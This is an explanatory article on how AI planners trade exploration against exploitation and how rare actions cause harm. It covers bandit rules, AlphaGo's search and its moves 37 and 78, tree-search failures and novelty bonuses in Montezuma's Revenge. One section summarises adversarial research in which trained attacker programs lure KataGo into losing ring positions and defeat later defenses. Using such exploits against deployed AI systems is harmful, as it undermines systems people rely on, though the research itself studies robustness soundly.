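# How AI planners explore unfamiliar actions, and the chance that a rare one does harm

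## How a planner chooses between known and unfamiliar actions

A planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences, such as a chess program or the software that steers a delivery robot. When a planner has to choose repeatedly using incomplete predictions, it faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. *Exploitation* means taking the action that looks best on current information. *Exploration* means taking an action, in simulation or in the world, at least partly to learn what it does. A planner that only exploits can repeat a mediocre action indefinitely, but exploring sometimes leads to results the planner cannot predict, and a few of those may be harmful.

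The problem came up early in medicine. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) traces one well-known solution to a 1933 paper by Thompson on medical trials, where the aim was to treat patients as well as possible while still learning which treatment was better. Exploring meant giving some patients a treatment that might turn out to be the worse one. Much of the later work concerns lower-stakes choices, such as which advertisement to show on a web page.

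A robot carries parcels from a depot to an office. It has used the main street 1,000 times and a path along a canal five times. The robot is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. A *state* is the agent's situation, including only what affects what happens next. Here, that means the robot's position, its battery charge and perhaps the weather. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as setting off along the canal. After each delivery the robot receives a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the sooner the parcel arrives. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each state.

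The *value* of a state or an action is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. Reward that comes later usually counts for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the value of reward shrinks with each step of delay, so that the total is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A robot that receives a reward of 0.6 on every delivery forever has a value of 0.6 / (1 − γ), which is 6 when γ is 0.9 and 60 when γ is 0.99. A low γ also shrinks the benefit of discovering a better route, since most of that benefit comes later.

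The simplest version of the trade-off has only one state. The robot faces the same choice every morning, and the route it takes today doesn't affect how good any route will be tomorrow. Researchers call this a *multi-armed bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The robot is like a gambler choosing among several machines, who can learn what each one pays only by playing it. Most of the standard rules for exploration come from this setting.

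### Four rules for choosing

Under the *greedy* rule, an agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how it can get stuck. Three actions succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that action rises, while the other two stay at 0.5. Further trials pull the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent may never learn that the other two actions are better. If the designers instead set the starting estimates above any reward the environment gives, even a greedy agent will try every action, because each trial lowers the estimate for the action taken and makes the untried ones look better by comparison.

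The *epsilon-greedy* rule takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all K actions, so each action other than the greedy one has a probability of ε/K at each step. Russo and colleagues object that the rule never stops trying an action, however unlikely it is to be the best. This wastes trials on actions that are merely inferior, and it also means the agent keeps taking a dangerous action at the same rate long after it has learned how bad the results are.

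A constant ε also reduces reward in the long run. *Regret* is the difference between the reward a reference policy would have earned and the reward the agent earned; for bandits, the reference is usually a policy that always takes the best action. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that regret grows in proportion to the number of steps when ε is constant, so they shrink ε over time. At step n they set it to cK/(d²n), where K is the number of actions, d is a lower bound on the gap in average reward between the best action and the next best, and c is a constant that should be above about 5. The formula gives 1 or more until n reaches cK/d², so the agent acts entirely at random until then. With 100 actions, d = 0.1 and c = 6, this takes 60,000 steps. In their simulations, a well-tuned version of this rule did best on most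 of seven test problems. It did worse when there were several inferior actions, especially if their rewards differed widely, because it explored all of them equally, including the worst.

*Upper confidence bound* rules replace the random picks with a calculation. Auer and colleagues' version, UCB1, gives each action i the score

average reward of i + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

and takes the action with the highest score. Here n is the number of steps so far and nᵢ the number of times the agent has taken action i. The square root is an *exploration bonus*, a quantity added to an action's estimated value because the agent knows little about it. The bonus makes the score an optimistic estimate: for a given number of trials, the chance that an action's true average lies above its score at step n is at most 1/n⁴.

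For the robot, n is 1,005. The street averages a reward of 0.6 over 1,000 trips, and its bonus is √(2 × 6.91 / 1,000), about 0.12, so its score is about 0.72. The canal path averages only 0.3 over five trips, but its bonus is √(2 × 6.91 / 5), about 1.66. The robot takes the canal path because its score is higher, at about 1.96.

A score of 1.96 is higher than any reward the robot could receive, so at this level of confidence five trips rule out almost no value for the canal path's average reward. UCB1 therefore keeps choosing an action with poor early results until it has tried it many times. If the path's average stays at 0.3, the robot will make about 75 more trips there before it goes back to the street. If all five trips had earned nothing, the path would still score 1.66, and the robot would take it another 22 times in a row, earning nothing each time, before the street's score was higher.

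UCB1 can't score an action that has never been tried, because its formula would divide by zero. In *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Cesa-Bianchi deals with this by starting the rule with one play of each machine. This is harmless with slot machines, but if one of a hundred actions destroys the agent, an agent that follows UCB1 is certain to take that action within its first hundred steps.

Auer and colleagues prove that, over n steps, UCB1 takes an inferior action an expected 8 ln n / Δ² times at most, plus a small constant, where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's. For a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 steps, this limit is a little over 800 trials. They also cite a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins that limits how far any rule can improve on this. A rule that does well across such problems must, in the long run, take each inferior action a number of times that grows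 at least as fast as the logarithm of n. To keep regret low in a bandit problem, an agent therefore has to keep returning to actions that it has good reason to think are worse.

In *Thompson sampling*, the agent holds a probability distribution over what each action's average reward might be. At each step it draws one value from each action's distribution, takes the action with the highest draw, and updates that action's distribution with the result. The agent therefore takes each action with exactly the probability that this action is the best one, given what it has seen, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses as a formula. If actions either succeed or fail, the agent can start with a uniform distribution for each action, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and then needs only to count each action's successes and failures.

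Russo and colleagues compare the rules using three actions. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. The Thompson figures below are theirs, and the others follow from the same counts.

| Probability of choosing | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
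| UCB1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.18 |

Given the same evidence, the chance that the agent takes the little-known action on its next step ranges from 0 to 100%, depending on the rule it uses. When epsilon-greedy explores, it is as likely to try the action that has often failed as the one that has hardly been tried. UCB1 and Thompson sampling both favor the action that might still turn out best, but Thompson sampling favors it less strongly.

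None of these rules calculates whether a particular trial is worth making. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* notes that neither Thompson sampling nor the upper-confidence-bound family comes from a standard optimisation principle such as dynamic programming, and it calls Thompson sampling a heuristic. An exact Bayesian calculation would have to account for everything the agent might learn from each choice and how it would use that knowledge later, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes as computationally intractable. The four rules use only the rewards and the number of trials behind them, so harm affects the choice only after it has happened, and only if it lowered the reward.

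### Where the exploration takes place

A planner can explore in three places, and the risk differs a great deal between them.

In *simulated search*, the planner uses a model of the environment to predict, before it moves, where various actions would lead, including some that look poor at first. Programs that play the board game Go use a confidence-bound bonus to decide which continuations deserve more computing time. A disastrous move in simulation wastes a fraction of a second but does no direct harm. Search can still lead to harm indirectly when the model is wrong. If the robot's map shows a railing along the canal where there is none, the search will rate the path as safe and the robot will act on that rating.

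*Training* is the period in which the agent changes its policy in response to the results of its actions. Whether exploration can do damage during training depends on what the actions affect. After a crash in a simulator or a video game, the designers can restart, but a robot that explores on real streets can cause a real crash. Some systems continue training for as long as they are in use. Russo and colleagues describe online recommendation systems that learn from users' responses to their recommendations, which means these systems experiment on their users.

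An exploratory choice has its full effect when the planner acts in the world, but the possible loss from a trial still varies. Russo and colleagues contrast a banner advertisement on a web page, which a company can test on a small share of its visitors, with a highway billboard, which may stay up for months in front of everyone who drives past. The company loses far more from a poor billboard than from a poor banner.

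The three places also affect one another. An agent that explored widely in a good simulator encounters fewer unexpected situations outside it, and has less need to experiment there. If the simulator was narrow, the agent knows less when it starts acting in the world, and it keeps whatever habit of trying things its training rewarded.

### Mistakes that an agent can undo, and mistakes that it cannot

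The guarantees for bandits depend on the assumption that the agent loses at most one step's reward on a bad trial and can choose any option again on the next step. This assumption may not hold when there is more than one state.

An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. A warehouse with a flat floor and staff who recharge the robot is nearly ergodic. The robot may waste an afternoon in the wrong aisle, but it can always get back to the depot. A *trap* is a state with bad prospects from which the agent cannot return, such as the bottom of a canal.

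Suppose the robot has 10,000 deliveries ahead of it, each worth 0.6 on the street, and ignore discounting. In a bandit problem, one trip along the canal can lose at most a single delivery's reward of 0.6. Now suppose that each trip along the canal carries a 1% chance that the robot falls in. A fall at the start loses about 6,000 units of future reward, so the expected loss from a single trip is about 60, as much as a hundred ordinary deliveries earn. The robot has a 95% chance of making five trips without a fall, so its record would probably contain no sign of the danger. UCB1 would still send the robot along the canal, because its bonus depends on nothing about the path except the number of trips.

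Whether an environment counts as ergodic also depends on whose losses its description includes. A robot that knocks over a pedestrian and continues to its next delivery has lost none of its own options, but the pedestrian's injury may be permanent. An agent whose states describe only its own position and battery will treat such an accident as recoverable, unless its designers gave it a reward that penalizes the accident.

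An *open environment* is one whose possible actions, states and harms the designers did not list in full. In a city, for example, the designers can enter the streets and the canal path in a table, but they will not have thought of an unlocked gate, or of crossing the frozen canal as a short cut. The rules above depend on a complete list of actions, because UCB1 uses a count for each action and epsilon-greedy uses the total number of actions. In an open environment, somebody has to decide what counts as the same action, and whether a thousand safe trips in summer are evidence about the first trip on ice.

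### Two meanings of "rare"

An action can be rare because its probability is low at each step or because the agent has never taken it before.

How likely a planner is to choose an action is separate from how familiar the action is, though people often confuse the two. An epsilon-greedy agent may give an action a probability of only 0.0001 at every step, but over a million steps it will take that action about a hundred times, so the action becomes familiar despite being improbable at each step. Suppose instead that a robot has used two routes and is given a third, an underpass it has never used. If the robot follows UCB1, it will take the underpass next with probability 1, whereas a greedy robot with a low starting estimate for untried routes will never take it.

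How to estimate an action's danger depends on whether the agent has tried it before. If an action is improbable but familiar, there are records of how often the agent took it and what followed. An untried action has no such record, so although its probability may be easy to read off from the policy, its consequences have to be predicted with a model, inferred from similar actions, or learned from someone who already knows them.

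Small probabilities add up over many steps. If an agent takes an action with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, it avoids the action on one step with probability 1 − p and on n steps in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it takes the action at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 and 100 actions picks at random on average once every 100 steps, and each random pick has a 1 in 100 chance of being any given action. The probability p that it takes a particular non-greedy action on a given step is therefore 0.0001. The chance that it takes that action at least once is 9.5% over 1,000 steps, about 63% over 10,000, and above 99.99% over 100,000. The number of steps n includes those taken by all copies of the agent, so at one step per delivery, a hundred robots with the same policy reach 10,000 steps after a hundred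 deliveries each.

The same formula applies when the action is common and the bad outcome is rare. Under UCB1, the robot would make 75 further trips along the canal. At a 1% risk per trip, the chance of losing it is 53%. Real cases are often less regular. If an agent takes a certain action only in one unusual situation, the action will occur in clusters or not at all, and an average over ordinary days will be a poor guide.

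If p changes from step to step, the chance of never picking the action is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step, so it depends on how fast p falls. If the agent with 100 actions explores with probability 1/n at step n, the chance that it picks a given action at random within 10,000 steps drops from 63% to about 9%, though it still approaches 100% if the agent runs forever. With probability 1/n², that chance never exceeds about 1.6%, however long the agent runs. But such an agent makes fewer than two random picks on average over its whole run, so nearly all of its 100 actions stay unknown to it.

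## AlphaGo's moves 37 and 78: prior probabilities and search budgets

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that each position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so it has to decide which moves are worth simulating. This is an exploration problem in which a bad trial wastes only computing time.

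Silver and colleagues built AlphaGo at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. AlphaGo directs most of its simulations to moves that a strong human would probably play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. A move that hardly any human would have chosen helped it win the second game, and it lost the fourth after Lee played an equally improbable move.

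### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is a method of choosing an action by simulating many possible futures and keeping statistics on them in a tree. The root of the tree is the current position, each branch is a move, and each branch leads to a further position. For every branch the program stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and their average result. The *search budget* is the number of simulations the program may run before it has to move. Each simulation has four steps:

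1. *Selection.* The program starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest score at each position, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds a new position to the tree, along with the legal moves from there. AlphaGo does this only once a branch has had more than a certain number of visits, which Silver and colleagues set at 40 and let the program adjust as it runs.
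3. *Evaluation.* It estimates who is winning. Earlier programs did this with a *rollout*, in which a fast and fairly crude policy plays the game to the end. AlphaGo averages the result of a rollout with the output of a *value network*, a neural network that predicts the winner from the position alone.
4. *Backup.* It adds the result to the statistics of every branch it followed, which changes the scores for the next simulation.

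When the search budget runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. A move with only a few visits can have a high average value by luck. Silver and colleagues chose the visit count because such outliers affect it less. If the most visited move differs from the one with the highest average value, AlphaGo searches for longer.

UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), the best-known version of the method, scores the moves at each position with the UCB1 formula, which requires trying every move at least once. With 250 moves per position, there are 62,500 sequences of two moves and more than 15 million sequences of three, so a program that tried everything once would use up its search budget before it had looked far ahead.

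### AlphaGo's selection rule

AlphaGo follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations through that move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. N(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. P(a) is the move's *prior probability*, the weight the program gives it before searching its consequences. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Silver and colleagues list it as 5 for AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015.

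The prior probabilities come from a *policy network*. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict the human's next move in positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen in training. A move's prior is therefore close to an estimate of how often a strong human would play it.

At the start of a search, the second term of the formula, the exploration bonus, is large, and the program mostly follows the priors. As a move collects visits, its bonus shrinks and the program relies more on the move's average result. UCB1 always gives a large bonus to an action that has had few trials. AlphaGo's rule multiplies the bonus by the prior P(a), so a move that humans almost never play gets a small bonus even if the program has never examined it.

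AlphaGo owes much of its strength to these priors. When Silver and colleagues replaced the policy network with a simpler predictor that relied on local patterns of stones, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077, a gap at which the full version would win about 99% of games. AlphaGo also played worse with priors from a second policy network, even though that network had improved by playing against itself and beat the first in more than 80% of games. Priors that guide exploration well have to leave some probability on alternative moves, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the stronger network had learned to favor a single best move, whereas humans choose a varied set of promising ones.

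The rule also gives a rough figure for how long an improbable move has to wait. Suppose that a move has had no visits and that its estimated value trails the leader's by Δ. Its bonus is c·P·√N. The leader's own bonus is small by then, so the unvisited move catches up when c·P·√N equals Δ, which happens at

N = (Δ / (c·P))²

The scale from −1 to 1 is two units wide, so a Δ of 0.1 is a difference of 5 percentage points in the chance of winning. With c = 5, the formula gives these waiting times:

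| Prior probability of the move | Visits needed if Δ = 0.1 | Visits needed if Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 0.0001 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.00001 | 4 million | 16 million |

If the prior is a tenth as large, the first visit takes a hundred times as long to come. Further visits also come slowly, because the bonus is divided by 1 + N(a). After 4 million simulations, a move with a prior of 0.0001 that still trails by 0.1 has had about nine visits. It would need about 67 million simulations to get more than 40, the point at which AlphaGo starts to compare the replies to a move. In 4 million simulations, UCB1 would have given about 12,000 visits to a move trailing by the same margin. An improbable move therefore depends on its first few evaluations. If they are good, Q(a) rises and the move gets more visits, but if they are poor, the program rarely visits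 it again.

These figures illustrate the rule and are not a reconstruction of AlphaGo's games. AlphaGo first rescales the policy network's probabilities with a "temperature" of 0.67. If 0.67 is an exponent, as the paper's notation suggests, a probability of 0.0001 becomes about 0.002 before the program scales the probabilities to sum to 1, and the wait for a first visit drops from 40,000 simulations to the hundreds or fewer. If 0.67 is a temperature in the more usual sense, the probability falls to about one in a million and the wait rises to hundreds of millions of simulations. The constants also come from the version that played Fan Hui, and DeepMind had a stronger version by the match with Lee.

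### The match in Seoul

AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game on March 10, 2016. Hassabis, who was DeepMind's chief executive during the match, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee took 15 minutes to decide on his reply, according to Bailey (2017) in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*.

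After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, and it gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* repeats both numbers. Neither account explains the calculation beyond a reference to "our data", but the numbers probably came from the policy network, which produces probabilities of this kind.

The figure is an estimate of what humans would do, and AlphaGo's own chance of playing move 37 may have been far higher. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than drawing one at random from the priors, so if the search clearly favored move 37, AlphaGo would have played it nearly every time in that position. Some randomness remains, because the rollouts involve random choices, the program randomly rotates or reflects the board before each network evaluation, and many parts of the search run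 at once. This could change which move AlphaGo plays if two moves were close. A low prior on an action is poor evidence that a planner will not take it, because the search may favor the action anyway.

The fourth game took place on March 13. According to the match log in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Commentators then praised Lee's move 78 as brilliant and identified AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

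### Whether one rule explains both moves

The selection rule plausibly explains move 37. The move was available at the root of the tree, where N includes every simulation, so even a small prior would have brought it some visits. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 rollouts per second per processor thread on an empty board, and the distributed version of AlphaGo they describe used 1,202 processors. With one thread per processor running at full speed, AlphaGo would have reached 40,000 simulations in a fraction of a second and 4 million in a few seconds. The real rate was probably lower, but players in Seoul had two hours each.

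The exploration bonus can only have brought the move its first visits, though. To become the most visited move, it also needed a higher average value than the other moves, early enough in the search to overtake them. If AlphaGo discovered the move after 40,000 simulations, it then had to send roughly another 40,000 through that move before it had the most visits. AlphaGo found move 37 because its search budget was large and its evaluations of the resulting positions were good.

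Lee played move 78, so AlphaGo could prepare for it only by finding it as a reply during its search. The program uses the same rule for the opponent's moves, with the values reversed, but N at a later position counts only the simulations that have reached that position. If a position two or three moves ahead receives 1% of all simulations, a reply there with a prior of 0.0001 and a Δ of 0.1 would get its first visit after about 4 million simulations at the root, compared with 40,000 for a similar move at the root itself. One explanation at the time was that AlphaGo's search had neglected Lee's move for this reason.

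This could explain why AlphaGo had not prepared for the move, but not why it replied badly with move 79. Once Lee had placed his stone, the prior probability of move 78 no longer mattered, because the new position was the root of the tree and AlphaGo could use its whole search budget on it. Either the important continuations also had low priors, or the program misjudged the positions they led to, or both.

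DeepMind's explanation is known mainly from secondhand notes on a talk given in June 2016 by Aja Huang, one of the paper's two lead authors. *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover, includes a transcript of his slide on the fourth game. The slide listed two possible causes. One was a *horizon effect*, in which a move's decisive consequence lies deeper than the program searches. The other was a weakness in the value network, with "too few similar positions in the training set". A participant in the thread understood that the latest version answered move 78 correctly, mostly because of further training. If so, better learned estimates were enough to fix the fault, which suggests that the selection rule was only part of the problem.

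The value network's training data help explain this kind of gap. Silver and colleagues trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that their programs had played. To vary the positions, they inserted one uniformly random move into each game and used the position that followed, so the data included the results of strange moves. But with around 250 legal moves, the chance of inserting a particular move at the right moment is about 0.4%, and only in games that have already reached a similar fight. Random moves therefore rarely produce positions in which an odd move is strong.

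According to beSUCCESS, David Silver, who led the research, said after the game that it was hard to know where AlphaGo had "holes in its knowledge" and that they would be hard to find through internal evaluations alone. AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs in the tests published before the match, but those tests could not show how it would do against a player who was looking for positions it had not learned.

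The two moves also show that a low prior can either reduce or increase the chance of harm. If a planner gives one of its own actions a low prior, it is less likely to examine that action and so less likely to take it, which helps if the action is dangerous. But if it gives a low prior to something that may happen afterwards, such as an opponent's reply, it may take an ordinary action because it never examined the unusual event that makes the action dangerous.

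### How slowly a search can correct itself

UCT eventually finds the best move if its budget is unlimited, because the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows that this can take extremely long. Its example is a tree of depth D with two actions at each position. If D is 20, action 2 at the first position gives a certain reward of 19/20, while action 1 leads to a second position. There, action 2 gives 18/20 and action 1 leads to a third. The reward for action 2 keeps falling until the last position, where it gives 0 and action 1 gives 1. The best policy is to choose action 1 every time, but at each of the first 19 positions this means turning down a larger reward than any available later, except the 1 at the end.

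Before the search has found the final reward, the average result of action 1 at the first position can be at most 18/20. It trails action 2 by at least 1/D, or 0.05, and the same is true at most of the positions below. If a position has had p visits and its action 1 has had m of them, UCT will choose action 1 again only when the bonus √(2 ln p / m) is at least 1/D. This means that p has to be at least

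exp(m / 2D²)

With D = 20, 2D² is 800. Suppose the search needs to visit some position 8,000 times before it finds the final reward. The position above it then needs at least e^(8,000/800) = e¹⁰ visits, or about 22,000. The position above that needs about 900 billion, and the next needs e raised to a power of more than a billion. Every further level adds another exponential. Coquelin and Munos give a tower of D − 1 exponentials, which is sometimes called hyperexponential growth.

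They also examined a version with a larger bonus, √(√p / m), which explores more and requires p to be at least m²/D⁴. With D = 20, D⁴ is 160,000, so if one position needs 1.6 million visits, the next three positions above it need at least 16 million, 1.6 billion and 16 trillion. Because each minimum depends on the square of the visits one level below, the number of visits grows double-exponentially with the depth of the tree.

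Coquelin and Munos calculate that a tree of depth 20 would take at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ simulations under the version with the larger bonus, but a mistake in their printed proof means it doesn't support that number. They add 1 + 2 + 3 in an exponent where repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4. With the correct exponents, the argument gives no useful bound. Each step squares the required number of visits and divides by D⁴, so the number grows only if it already exceeds D⁴, and their chain starts from two. Orseau and Munos published repaired proofs in 2024 that recover both kinds of growth, and they extended the double-exponential result to the selection rule used in AlphaGo.

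The delay arises because UCB1's bonus is designed for slot machines, whose average payout does not depend on how the gambler plays the other machines. In a tree, a move's true value depends on its best continuation, but its recorded average also includes the poor continuations that the search tried while it was still learning. The bonus does not allow for this, so a move's score can stay below its true value for a very long time.

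Coquelin and Munos describe a safer rule with a bonus that is larger near the root, where more levels remain to search. With high probability, its scores are upper bounds on the values of the moves, but it wastes a great deal of search. At depth 20, one term of the upper bound on its regret is about 1.7 billion. If one branch contained only rewards of 0 and the other only rewards of 1, the rule would still divide its time almost equally between them for a period exponential in the depth. They also propose a method for trees in which the outcomes within a branch are similar. That method can discard a poor branch after a small sample, but the assumption of similarity fails when a single rare continuation is far better or worse than its neighbors.

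In a game, a search that misses a win for one player also misses a loss for the other. If it takes a very long time to find the opponent's best line, it will overrate the move that allows that line until it finds it.

### Traps a few moves deep

Coquelin and Munos's tree is artificial, but ordinary games have a simpler version of the same problem. In 2010, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied *shallow traps*, positions in which a player's mistake lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. They found that such traps are common in chess, even in games between grandmasters, but unlikely in Go. An exhaustive search to a fixed depth finds every trap within that depth, but UCT often missed them, and much of its search went to lines far deeper than the trap.

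Averaging makes the danger hard to see. Suppose a chess move allows 35 replies, and the player who made it has a 60% chance of winning after 34 of them but is certain to lose after the other. A search that has tried each reply once gives the move an average of about 58%, so it looks almost as good as a safe move with a 60% chance, although a competent opponent would win every time. The search corrects this quickly if the winning reply stands out after one visit. But if the opponent needs three precise moves in a row, each one of 35 options, random play finds the whole sequence about once in 43,000 attempts. Until the search finds it, the first of those moves looks no better than the others.

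Good priors and a good value network reduce the problem. Hassabis notes that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, beat the strongest specialized chess programs of its time. Like AlphaGo, it used tree search guided by neural networks, and it succeeded even though chess is full of shallow traps. The networks can identify many dangerous positions before the search finds the moves that make them dangerous.

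A larger search budget usually improves a program's choices, but it can make them worse. Researchers have known since around 1980 that deeper exhaustive search can lead to worse decisions in some artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan reported in 2022 that the same can happen with UCT, in a family of games they designed for the purpose. Their result does not show that this is common in chess or Go, where more search has reliably made programs stronger.

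### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

For several years, later Go programs seemed to have overcome AlphaGo's weakness. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), the open-source program KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78. The comparison covers only one position, which every Go program developer knew about by then.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo had a different and more serious weakness. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games, even with KataGo at settings that normally make it superhuman. The second program was a poor Go player by ordinary standards. In its most effective strategy, it led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts could learn the strategy and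 win without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

KataGo lost less often as its search budget grew, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat any human in normal play. Extra search probably had a limited effect because the error affects both the priors and the evaluations. If the networks treat the ring as safe, they give low priors to moves that defend it and overly favorable evaluations to positions where it is in danger. The search then has to reach the capture itself, many moves ahead, before any simulation returns a clearly bad result.

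In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on positions that people had constructed to resemble the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with further variants of the ring.

The probability that KataGo fails depends on its opponent, so an estimate of how rarely it fails has to specify the opponent. KataGo almost never made this mistake in ordinary games, because ordinary opponents did not lead it into such positions. Against an opponent that looked for them, it made the mistake in nearly every game.

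### What a simulated trial costs

The robot in the earlier example loses reward each time it takes a poor route, so UCB1 limits how often an agent takes inferior actions. In a simulated search, however, trying a poor move uses about as much computing time as trying a good one, and the only loss that matters comes from the move the program finally plays. The appropriate measure is therefore *simple regret*, the difference in value between the best action and the one the planner chooses at the end of its search.

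The two aims call for different patterns of exploration. Suppose two actions have rewards between 0 and 1, and their average rewards so far differ by 0.1. After a million trials, UCB1 will have tried the action with the lower average only about 2,500 times, and a second million trials will add about 200 more. This is sensible if the reward lost on each trial of an inferior action matters. But if the ranking is wrong, the search uses nearly all of its remaining trials on the action it has already tried most, and gathers little evidence that could correct the mistake.

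A planner that divides its trials equally learns faster which of two actions is better. If their true averages differ by 0.1, the chance that the worse action comes out ahead after n total trials is at most exp(−0.005n), or about 0.7% after 1,000 trials. With 250 actions, equal division would waste most of the trials on hopeless actions, so a practical method might try every action equally, discard the worse half, and repeat with the rest. UCT has no such stage. It uses a rule designed for situations where trying a bad action causes a real loss, even though its own trials are simulated and use little computing time.

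Simulated trials are especially valuable when an action carries a small risk of serious harm. If the canal path has a 1% chance of a fall on each trip, a planner that simulates 300 trips has a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The owners would lose three robots on average if they ran those 300 trips on the real path.

This advantage depends on the accuracy of the simulator. A Go program contains the exact rules, so every simulated move leads to the same position as the real move would. AlphaGo's errors were in its estimates of who was winning, and a deep enough search can check those estimates against the final score. The robot has no such check. Its map shows a railing that doesn't exist, so a million simulated trips will produce no falls, and more simulations will only make the planner's wrong estimate more precise.

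A wide search can also favor the actions whose values the simulator estimates least accurately. Suppose a planner compares 250 equally good actions. The simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 for 240 familiar actions and 0.2 for ten unfamiliar ones, where data is scarce. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking familiar action will typically appear about 0.06 better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 0.3 better. The planner will choose an unfamiliar action about 99% of the time, even though its selection rule contains no bonus for novelty.

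## Montezuma's Revenge: exploration bonuses that draw an agent to danger

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 video game in which the player guides an explorer through underground rooms, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps and enemies. Most agents trained on it learn a policy by playing the game over and over. Unlike AlphaGo, which could try a move in simulation before playing it, they do not search ahead, so they find out what an action does only by taking it. A fatal mistake does little harm, because the game starts again.

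### Why random actions are not enough

The game's first level has 24 rooms. At each step the agent receives an image of the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward depends on the points it gains. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that these rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. An agent that acts at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

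Random exploration is slow here because the agent has to make many suitable choices in a row, and the probabilities multiply. If it needed ten particular actions in a row and picked each with a probability of 1/18, it would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The odds in the real game are better because many different sequences lead to the key. But the agent earns no reward until it reaches the key, so it gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer.

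DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari games, explored with the epsilon-greedy rule. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, *Montezuma's Revenge* was the only game in which DQN scored 0% of the human average. Humans average about 4,750 points in the game, and later programs reached about 2,500 without any special method of exploration.

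### A reward for novelty

Designers can make exploration less haphazard by adding an exploration bonus to the agent's reward. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a count N of its visits to each state and receives

reward from the game + β/√N

where β sets the size of the bonus. A state that the agent has seen 10,000 times earns a hundredth of the bonus of a state it has seen once.

UCB1's bonus affects only the current choice, but a bonus added to the reward also raises the value of every state that leads to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is 100 steps away adds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, to the value of the agent's current state. The agent can therefore learn to cross several familiar rooms to reach an unfamiliar one, which it would hardly ever do by picking actions at random. As it keeps visiting the new room, the bonus there shrinks and other places become more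 attractive.

Simple counts don't work well with images, because two screens that differ by one pixel count as different states and nearly every state looks new. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the counts with *pseudo-counts*. They trained a model to estimate how probable each image is, given the images so far. If the model gives an image a probability of ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

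ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the agent treats the image as if it had seen it about ten times, even if it has only seen similar ones. With this bonus, DQN explored 15 rooms and averaged about 3,700 points.

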